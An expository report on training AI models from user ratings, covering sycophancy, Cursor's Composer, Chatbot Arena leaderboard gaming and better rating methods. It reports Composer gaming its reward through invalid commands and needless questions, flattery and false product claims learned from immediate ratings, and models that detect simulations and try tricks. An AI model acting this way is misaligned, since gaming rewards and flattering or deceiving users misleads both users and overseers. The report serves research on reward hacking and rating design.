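OpenAI's later reports put more emphasis on vulnerable users. *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* reports 65 to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses after work with more than 170 mental health experts. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the models that ChatGPT began using that August, has no section on sycophancy but includes tests for emotional reliance. In long simulated conversations, the share of acceptable replies fell from 98.9% for the previous model to 96.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, and from 96.7% to 90.1% on self-harm. Only the fall on self-harm was statistically significant. OpenAI saw no corresponding increase in bad responses in its online experiments, so it released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

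In April 2025, OpenAI relied on evidence that people liked the model. This time it used online experiments to look for harmful replies, which is much closer to what it needed to know. But a short live experiment can easily miss failures that are rare in ordinary use, whereas OpenAI had built the simulated conversations to provoke them.

OpenAI still uses its users' reactions. The GPT-5 system card describes a router that decides which model answers each request. OpenAI trains it continuously on measured correctness, users' preferences and the moments when they switch models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a different use. OpenAI has reasoning models search past conversations for users whose mood worsened, then work out whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules.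 In one, a user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background but could not do.

Sheahan states that OpenAI does not target users' mood in this work, so the search itself gives a model no incentive to cheer people up. But the search finds some failures more easily than others. A user who loses data to a faulty spreadsheet macro will complain, while a user pleased by an undeserved compliment leaves no sign of a problem for the search to find.

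Commercial pressure has also continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The following January, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. It announced the change in its *Model Release Notes*, as it had promised to do for small updates.

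### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, much more often than OpenAI updates ChatGPT. Each five-hour cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts these into rewards, adjusts the model, runs coding tests to check that it has not become worse, and releases the new version.

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. They give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor bases its rewards on user responses of this kind, so the first two figures mainly show that training improved what it rewarded. Faster replies could also have made users happier. Cursor has since moved on to Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

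Composer had meanwhile learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first was to issue invalid commands on hard tasks, which worked because Cursor discarded those examples. Training could have produced this behaviour without any intention, though Jackson and colleagues call the commands deliberate. Training made failed attempts less likely, so the probability of other outputs had to rise, and invalid commands were not penalised until Cursor began counting them as negative examples.

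The second was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) points out that code it never wrote could not earn a penalty. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they reject it, while a question scores 0. Asking is then better whenever the chance of acceptance is below 50%. That is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but Composer could also ask about every difficult task without penalty. In Cursor's real reward formula, too, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the formula, though it does not explain how.

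This behaviour could even have improved one of the published results, because a larger share of a model's edits will survive if it edits only when it is confident. Jackson and colleagues do not report whether they ran the comparison before or after the fix.

### Whether real users make gaming harder

Cursor accepts that reward hacking is a greater risk when training on live use, because a model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores the data. But Jackson and colleagues also argue that people who are trying to finish their work will notice when a model cheats, whereas a simulation would just give it a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but both of Composer's tricks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

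The argument is stronger for coding than for conversation. Programmers often find out quickly whether code works, and Cursor usually gets their reaction within an hour. Each cycle uses data from the current version or one very close to it, so Cursor also collects fresh evidence on the model's newest behaviour. Gao and colleagues expected fresh labels to reduce over-optimisation. Training on real use also removes a problem that Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, describes in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment, and they then try tricks to raise their reward.

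Cursor's staff, however, noticed the excess questions by watching the rate of edits, and the company does not credit users' complaints with exposing either trick. A user whose task failed because of an invalid command may well have been annoyed, but the system had discarded that example, so the annoyance could not affect the score and discourage the model from doing it again.

The GPT-4o update supports both sides of the argument. Users exposed the flattery within days, much as Jackson and colleagues would predict, but the test users whose reactions OpenAI was measuring had preferred the flattering version. Meta's users likewise gave the friendlier chatbot more hearts as its predicted helpfulness fell. People are good at reporting failures they can see and dislike, but some failures stay hidden. A programmer may keep an edit for months before finding that it created a security hole, and until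 then Cursor's measure would count the edit as a success.

Cursor expects to learn from longer tasks in future. Users will then react less often but will judge a finished result, so their feedback would be closer to a hindsight rating. For now, a five-hour cycle allows more than thirty versions a week, so a new trick can spread quickly between checks, but Cursor can also remove it quickly.

### Gaming the user and gaming the log

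Flattery and invalid commands are both ways to avoid honest work, but only flattery depends on users misjudging the result. If every user were replaced by a patient expert who knew how each task turned out, GPT-4o's flattery would no longer be rewarded, and neither would the false booking confirmations that simulated users had rewarded. Composer's invalid commands would work as well as before, because the system would discard the expert's verdict too. Its needless questions would also still work, unless the reward formula penalised the time they waste.

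Even an expert might press the heart at the end of a useful conversation with Meta's system, which would then record a sound judgement of the conversation as approval of the goodbye. Meta's more cheerful tone, by contrast, appealed to users directly.

Cursor could close the gap in its log by keeping the examples it had been discarding, without asking users anything new. That would not have fixed OpenAI's update, because the ratings would have favoured agreement even if its system recorded every thumbs-up correctly.

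### Finding which change caused the behaviour

Of the three companies, Meta gives the clearest evidence that a particular reward changed its model. It varied only the weight on that reward during training and assigned users at random to the resulting versions. However, Meta removed the numbers from its chart of predicted and live rates of heart reactions, so readers cannot check those rates.

OpenAI changed at least three things at once. Isolating the effect of the thumbs signal would require a version of the update without that signal but otherwise unchanged. OpenAI suspects that the changes caused the problem in combination, and testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions. It has published no such comparison and no figure for how much sycophancy rose. It says only that each change may have contributed and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Hill and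 Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that teams inside OpenAI examined HH and found that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Both accounts agree that ratings played a part, but nobody outside the company can tell how large it was.

Company accounts are also selective. Cursor described two cases of reward gaming that it had caught and fixed, which shows that the problem occurs in a working product but not how often, or how many cases Cursor missed. In Anthropic's 2026 figures, potentially disempowering conversations on Claude.ai earned more thumbs-up than average, but the figures cover only the ratings, not the behaviour of a model trained on them.

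OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a much fuller investigation of a less serious fault. It describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Two-thirds of the mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced only 2.5% of responses. Researchers compared pairs of outputs on the same task, one with a creature and one without, and checked which output each reward scored higher. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

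That reward did not come from users' ratings, but OpenAI could use the same comparison to measure how far a thumbs signal favours flattery. The investigation also found that a habit can spread beyond the setting that rewards it. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion in responses that did not use that personality. Some of the model's outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, later became training examples, which probably strengthened the habit. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, so it had to add an instruction to that model's coding product to prevent the mentions.

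## Competing for ratings: AI leaderboards and rated human services

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor used their users' reactions to improve their own products, so they gained nothing from misleading reactions. A public ranking creates a different incentive, because a high position brings a developer publicity and customers whether or not its model deserves it. Teachers, doctors and freelancers can face a similar incentive when ratings affect their careers. Researchers have compared some teachers' and doctors' ratings with what happened to their students and patients months or years later.

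### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena is a public website that began in 2023 as an academic project and now belongs to a company called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported that these votes agreed well with experts' judgements. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes, and its annualised revenue had reached $100 million.

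Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, but with one score for each AI model instead of one for each response. It uses a scale borrowed from chess, on which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of decisive votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%. Neighbouring models are often only a few points apart, so a small error in a score can move a model several places.

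### Publishing the best of many scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete there. They found that developers could test several anonymous versions of a model at once, see the scores privately and publish only the version they liked best. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

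A developer can raise its ranking by submitting several versions of a model and publishing only the best score, even if the versions are identical. Suppose it submits 27 copies of one model, each with a true score of 1300. After about 1,200 votes, the standard error of a score is roughly 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, two standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1320. A rival that submits a single model with a true score of 1310 will rank below the developer's model about four times in five.

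This inflation fades if people keep voting. After another 10,800 votes on the published copy, the lucky early votes make up a tenth of the total, and the expected excess falls from 20 points to 2.

Real variants differ, which makes the gain larger and longer-lasting. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring of 27 will appear about 45 points above their average, and about 36 of those points will remain however many new votes are collected, because voters do prefer that version. But if the versions differ mainly in tone, its answers may be no more accurate than the others'.

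Arena replied that the effect of selection is small, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to nothing as votes accumulate. It argued that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This reply is sound about luck but less convincing about the 36 points, because "better" here means only more popular with Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues' estimates come from a simulation, and Arena objected that they had chosen its spread of scores arbitrarily. Their paper also gives inconsistent estimates, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

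In a test on the live site, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. As Arena pointed out, the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. The gap is therefore no evidence of a fault in the scoring, but the overlap also means that chance alone could put four models between identical copies. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

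The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew this. Even if every developer knew, the policy would favour companies with dozens of variants to test.

### Training on the leaderboard's data

A developer that runs its own model for Arena also receives the prompts that visitors send to that model, so more variants bring in more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena accused the paper of undercounting open models and put their share at 40.9%. The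 paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

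| Training examples from Arena | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, but knowledge did not improve. Arena fairly objects that GPT-4o judged these contests, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the trained models. Some of the gain may also reflect real improvement, since a model trained on the questions people ask should answer them better. The experiment can't separate that improvement from learning what GPT-4o rates highly.

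### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported in its launch post that "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, which was enough for second place. The version that people could download was different.

Arena's operators responded within days. In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model to optimise for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April.

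The fall of thirty places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly equal scores and some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older systems. But it shows how much a ranking can depend on which version a developer submits. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

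### Correcting votes for style

Arena had already begun to adjust its scores for presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds a few terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + weights × (style of A − style of B)

The style terms cover an answer's length and how many headings, lists and bold phrases it has. The difference in length is measured relative to the combined length of both answers, so 40 words against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The fit uses the votes to estimate each term's weight and each model's strength together. If voters tend to choose longer answers whichever model writes them, the length term accounts for that preference, so it no longer raises a wordy model's estimated strength.

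Length had by far the largest weight, in line with the length bias in other rating data. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Arena later tried adding emojis and tone to the correction. Before any correction, very cheerful answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena found that with these additions, the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

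The correction relies on correlations, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and the length term would then wrongly lower the model's score. The method also adjusts only for features that somebody has thought to measure. Even if padding no longer helps, a developer could still gain from flattery, which is much harder to count than bold phrases.

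### The rules since 2025

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena has done neither. Its rules in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. But once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

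Arena did adopt other safeguards. It keeps a public list of the models it has retired. A developer who wants a score for an upcoming model must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version the public will get, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This rule directly addresses the confusion over Llama 4. Since September 2025, Arena has also labelled the scores of anonymously tested models as preliminary until enough people have voted on the models after release. If the early votes still count, 2,000 new votes would reduce the 20-point excess in the example of 27 copies to between 7 and 8 points.

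Researchers have shown that coordinated voters could shift a leaderboard's ranking if they can tell which model wrote which answer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites work showing that removing a handful of votes can change which model comes first. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several defences. Arena discards conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

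Some of Arena's newer measures don't depend on votes, but they can have other flaws. Its ranking of AI agents included a score for how well a model responds to correction. Until September 2026, this score counted only whether the model fixed a mistake after a user had pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

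In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with a check of factual accuracy, because voters seldom have time to verify what they read. Later that month, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it began using reward models trained on its users' votes to rank AI models. These rankings are cheaper to produce, but a developer who optimises for them could exploit errors in the reward models as well as voters' tastes.

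### Teachers and later grades

An Arena vote records a first impression. Teaching is an easier field in which to study whether people who make a good first impression also do lasting good, because students go on to take harder courses.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, so keen students could not pick the best ones. It gives all sections of a core course the same exams. It also requires students to take more advanced courses afterwards, so weak students could not avoid them.

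Professors whose students did well in the first course tended to get better ratings, but those students did worse, on average, in the related courses that followed. Higher ratings also went with worse later results. More experienced professors and professors with doctorates had students who did worse at first but better later. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may stick to the exam material, while others teach more broadly. The multitask model predicts a similar shift of effort when only one part of the work counts towards pay. The effects were small, however. In introductory calculus, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results in that course by about 0.05 standard deviations.

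In *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found much the same at a civilian university, Bocconi in Milan, which had also assigned students to classes at random. Professors whose students did better in later courses received worse ratings. The ratings also varied with the weather, which suggests that students were partly reporting how pleasant the experience had been.

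Hoffmann and Oreopoulos (2009), in *Professor Qualities and Student Achievement*, reported a result more favourable to ratings. In first-year courses at the University of Toronto, students' ratings were a better guide to a professor's influence than rank or salary. The study looked mainly at grades and dropouts in the same course and at how many further courses students took, so it doesn't contradict the finding about later grades. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) pooled studies that compared sections of the same course. After adjusting for the unreliability of small studies, they found almost no correlation between ratings and learning. The safest reading is that student ratings contain little information about learning, and that in at least two universities higher ratings were associated with worse long-term learning.

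### Patients, spending and deaths

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), the best-known study of patients, used a US national survey in which 51,946 adults rated how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and made time for them. The researchers compared the most and least satisfied quarters, adjusting for health, insurance, income and earlier spending. In the year after their ratings, the most satisfied patients spent 8.8% more on health care and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, although they made slightly fewer emergency visits. Among the 36,428 people whom the researchers could track for deaths, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

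One explanation for the link between high patient ratings and deaths is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do them no good. Another is that seriously ill people get more attention and are grateful for it, so illness could account for both the ratings and the deaths. This second explanation is hard to rule out because patients weren't randomly assigned to doctors, and survey questions about health can miss a great deal.

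Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the same survey and found support for the second explanation. Satisfaction predicted deaths from causes that medical care could not have prevented, but not preventable deaths. Only one of the five questions, about whether the doctor spent enough time with the patient, predicted mortality by itself. More than half of patients moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so a single rating is a poor measure of the care someone receives over several years. The relationship can reverse in hospitals. Glickman, Boulding and colleagues (2010) studied 6,467 heart-attack patients at 25 US hospitals and found that hospitals with more satisfied patients had lower death rates.

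The claim that pleasing patients kills them is therefore weak, but there is better evidence that patients reward treatment they don't need. Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018) examined 8,437 online consultations for respiratory infections, most of which antibiotics cannot help. Patients gave five stars to 90.9% of consultations that ended with an antibiotic, 86.0% of those that ended with some other prescription and 72.5% of those that ended with no prescription. Some of the patients given antibiotics may have needed them, but a doctor who wanted better ratings could easily conclude from these figures that it was worth prescribing antibiotics unnecessarily.

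### When raters don't want to do harm

Students and patients mostly rate people in confidence, but employers on online labour marketplaces rate freelancers in public, and a bad rating can keep a freelancer from getting their next job. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that the share of perfect five-star ratings on one such marketplace rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

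The rise in public ratings seems to reflect lower standards among employers, not only better freelancers or the departure of the worst. The marketplace also asked employers for private ratings that freelancers could not see, and these did not rise in the same way. The comments that accompanied a given number of stars also became less favourable over time. Filippas and colleagues argue that rating inflation reinforces itself. As the average rises, a four-star rating harms a freelancer more, so a mildly disappointed employer who wants to avoid causing harm gives five. When the marketplace began to show freelancers' aggregated private scores to other employers, those scores started to rise too.

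On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, standards rose. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes that marked both answers as bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among people who kept voting, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase. Their preferences between models were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of decisive votes. Chen and colleagues think better models elsewhere had raised people's expectations.

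Pity probably matters little when people rate AI systems. An employer may feel sorry for a freelancer, but a voter has no such reason to be lenient with an anonymous chatbot. The exception is when raters believe that a person's job depends on the score, as customers of a support service might. Rising expectations cause a different problem for developers. A company that tracks its share of thumbs-up could see it fall while its model stays the same, and might then retrain the model to win back approval it had lost only because users expected more.

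### Which lessons apply to trained models

The findings on teaching don't depend on professors' motives, because students rated the first course before they could tell how well it had prepared them for the next. An AI tutor trained on end-of-session ratings would have the same problem. A student who is given the solution at once may well press thumbs-up more often than one who has to struggle for it, and the difference in what they learned would appear only in the exam.

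How professionals respond to such incentives depends much more on motive. A doctor can refuse to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic and accept a lower rating, because professional standards and the patient's health also matter to the doctor. A policy has a comparable restraint only if its earlier training or another part of its reward supplies one. Training can also use millions of ratings, while a professor may see a few hundred evaluation forms a year. Studies of people could therefore understate how far a model would go to get the same ratings. A model could even learn to beg for five stars, which seems to require a human motive, if begging raised its ratings.

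The developers are the people with motives on the leaderboard. They decide how many variants to submit and which score to publish, so disclosure rules and the risk of embarrassment can influence them, as Meta's experience suggests. Publishing every private score would remove much of the benefit of testing 27 variants, but it would not stop a developer from training a single model on what voters like and submitting that.

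## Tests of better ways to collect ratings

Disclosure rules do not change what people reward when they rate, but developers can try to change it by altering when they ask for ratings, whom they ask, what raters see and how the ratings become a reward. Researchers usually judge such a change by whether the new ratings are more accurate. Many experiments stop before the harder test of whether the ratings stay accurate once a system is optimised on them. This test is harder because training favours the responses that the ratings overvalue.

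### Rating after the outcome

A shopper who rates an assistant at the end of a chat about buying a television has to guess whether the television will do what the assistant promised, and the assistant's claims influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the foresight value and the hindsight value of a conversation, which ordinary ratings do not separate. Foresight value is the benefit the user expects given their current beliefs, so an assistant can raise it by making the user believe something false. Hindsight value depends on what happens afterwards, so a false promise does not raise it.

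The paper also calculates how much hindsight a rater needs. Suppose each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit at any step can vary by at most R. A rater who has seen N steps of consequences can misjudge the difference between two responses by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the largest possible difference is 10 points. The potential error is 9 points for a rater who has seen no consequences, 1.1 for one who has seen 20 steps and 0.05 for one who has seen 50.

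Waiting for real consequences is slow, and some of them are harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A language model predicts what the user will do and what will happen as a result, and the rater sees this prediction before rating. The prediction of how a product will turn out can be made without using the conversation, so that the assistant cannot make it more favourable by exaggerating.

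In the main experiment, the assistant could see the prices and features of three products. The user could not see the features and saw the prices only in some cases. A larger model played a user who needed a particular feature, asked about it, and then bought one product or none. The user's benefit was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature, and up to 1 for buying a product with it, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. The simulated user rated the service either immediately or after "partial hindsight", meaning limited information about the outcome. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

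| Training method | When the simulated user rated | Average rating | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | After partial hindsight, predicted by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | At once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

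Training on immediate ratings left users worse off than if they had bought nothing. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on a different kind of rating. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return it.

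| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest version. This is good evidence that changing the time of the rating can still help after optimisation. However, a language model supplied the ratings for training, and people only judged the finished systems, using answers prepared in advance. The simulation also had a complete table of product features, but no such table exists for advice on whether to leave a job. A model that predicts the outcome badly would pass its errors on to the policy.

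Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so an assistant that talked people out of a suitable purchase would have avoided the penalty. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained learned to talk users out of booking when it could no longer lie. Ratings given in hindsight also miss harm that users never discover, as when Claude.ai users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up.

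Other work gives more support to the claim that ratings can mislead than to the proposed ways of collecting better ones. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Someone who overestimates a robot may approve of a short but dangerous route that the trained robot cannot manage. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that judgements made during an interaction can mislead when its consequences come later.

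### Coming back and being glad of it

Retention, the share of users who come back, is an imperfect substitute for a hindsight rating. It is easy to collect and reflects experience since the first visit, but people return out of habit or dependence as well as satisfaction, and someone whose problem is solved may have no reason to return. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, replies that took participants' side in a conflict made them more likely to use the source again and less willing to repair the relationship. Rewarding retention would have favoured the same replies as rewarding immediate ratings. OpenAI's flattering HH version also did well on both measures.

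Social media companies have optimised on user behaviour for much longer. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter users engaged with to what they said they wanted. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

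Twitter's own experiments had already found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues found that users liked the tweets this ranking selected only slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) and liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). The ranking also selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Angry replies count as engagement, and *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that this can create a feedback loop in which users argue with posts that offend their values and the algorithm shows them more. The paper leaves the causal test to future work.

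Ranking by stated preference also had a drawback. When the researchers re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by what the user said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem.

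The re-ranking used only tweets that users had already rated, half of them chosen for engagement. A platform that optimised on stated preferences would have millions of posts to choose from, and writers would adapt to the new rule. Northwestern University (2026) describes a live two-month experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters. The feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. This is evidence that a less engaging feed need not drive people away, but it does not test stated preferences as a target, because the designers chose what to demote.

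Asking a chatbot's users a week later "did this help you decide?" would probably be better than counting visits. But a user the chatbot had persuaded to make a bad decision could still answer yes.

### The asker or an independent rater

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model will become more sycophantic if the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because people who state a misconception usually believe it, while an independent rater may not.

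An invented example shows how much the choice of raters could matter. Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that answer 30% of the time. If the only raters are the askers, who all hold the misconception, the reward gap in favour of agreement is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If independent raters are used instead and a fifth of them hold the misconception, they choose agreement 40% of the time and the gap is −0.4. For a policy that starts by agreeing 20% of the time, training at β = 1 raises agreement to 50% with the askers' ratings and lowers it to 14% with the independent ratings.

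Shapira and colleagues state the conjecture without testing it, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the records that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, Chatbot Arena voters, who rate answers to their own questions, favoured agreement with bad moral claims far more than paid annotators did. But the datasets also differed in their prompts and models, and paid annotators sometimes write their own prompts. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, participants preferred the endorsing reply less strongly in a dispute of their own than when they imagined themselves in a stranger's. However, their own disputes were more ambiguous and the conversations longer, which may have affected the result.

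A direct test would be to show the same pairs of answers to the person who asked the question and to a stranger, train one model on each set of ratings, and compare how often the two models endorse false claims.

Independent raters do not know what the asker needed and never find out whether the advice worked, so they cannot give hindsight ratings. Such a test might miss this drawback. A developer could ask the user what happened and have someone else rate the answer. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues tried this. This division would not help with a misconception that most people share, or with a confident tone that impresses strangers as much as it impresses the asker.

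### Critiques and evidence for raters

Raters also miss errors because checking is hard. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out problems in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on those rankings. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell a useful critique from one that only sounded expert.

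CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent problems than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

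The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT criticised an answer, a person reviewed the answer and the critique together. In 24% of these cases, the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave comparably low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes CriticGPT look more useful than it is, because the 24% appears to cover only answers it had criticised, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. Some reviewers may also have deferred to a plausible critique.

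*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested for deference of this kind at Google DeepMind. Raters checked whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

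On these hard sentences, the researchers varied what the raters could see of the fact-checker's work. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations were more accurate than unassisted raters when its verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments did not help.

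When the human raters were given quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that gain, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again and the comparison group was unassisted raters from the first round. In a later round, when the pool had more practice, unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences, and showing the assistant's verdict with its reasoning and confidence made raters less accurate. An assistant that helps new annotators could therefore mislead the same people a few months later.

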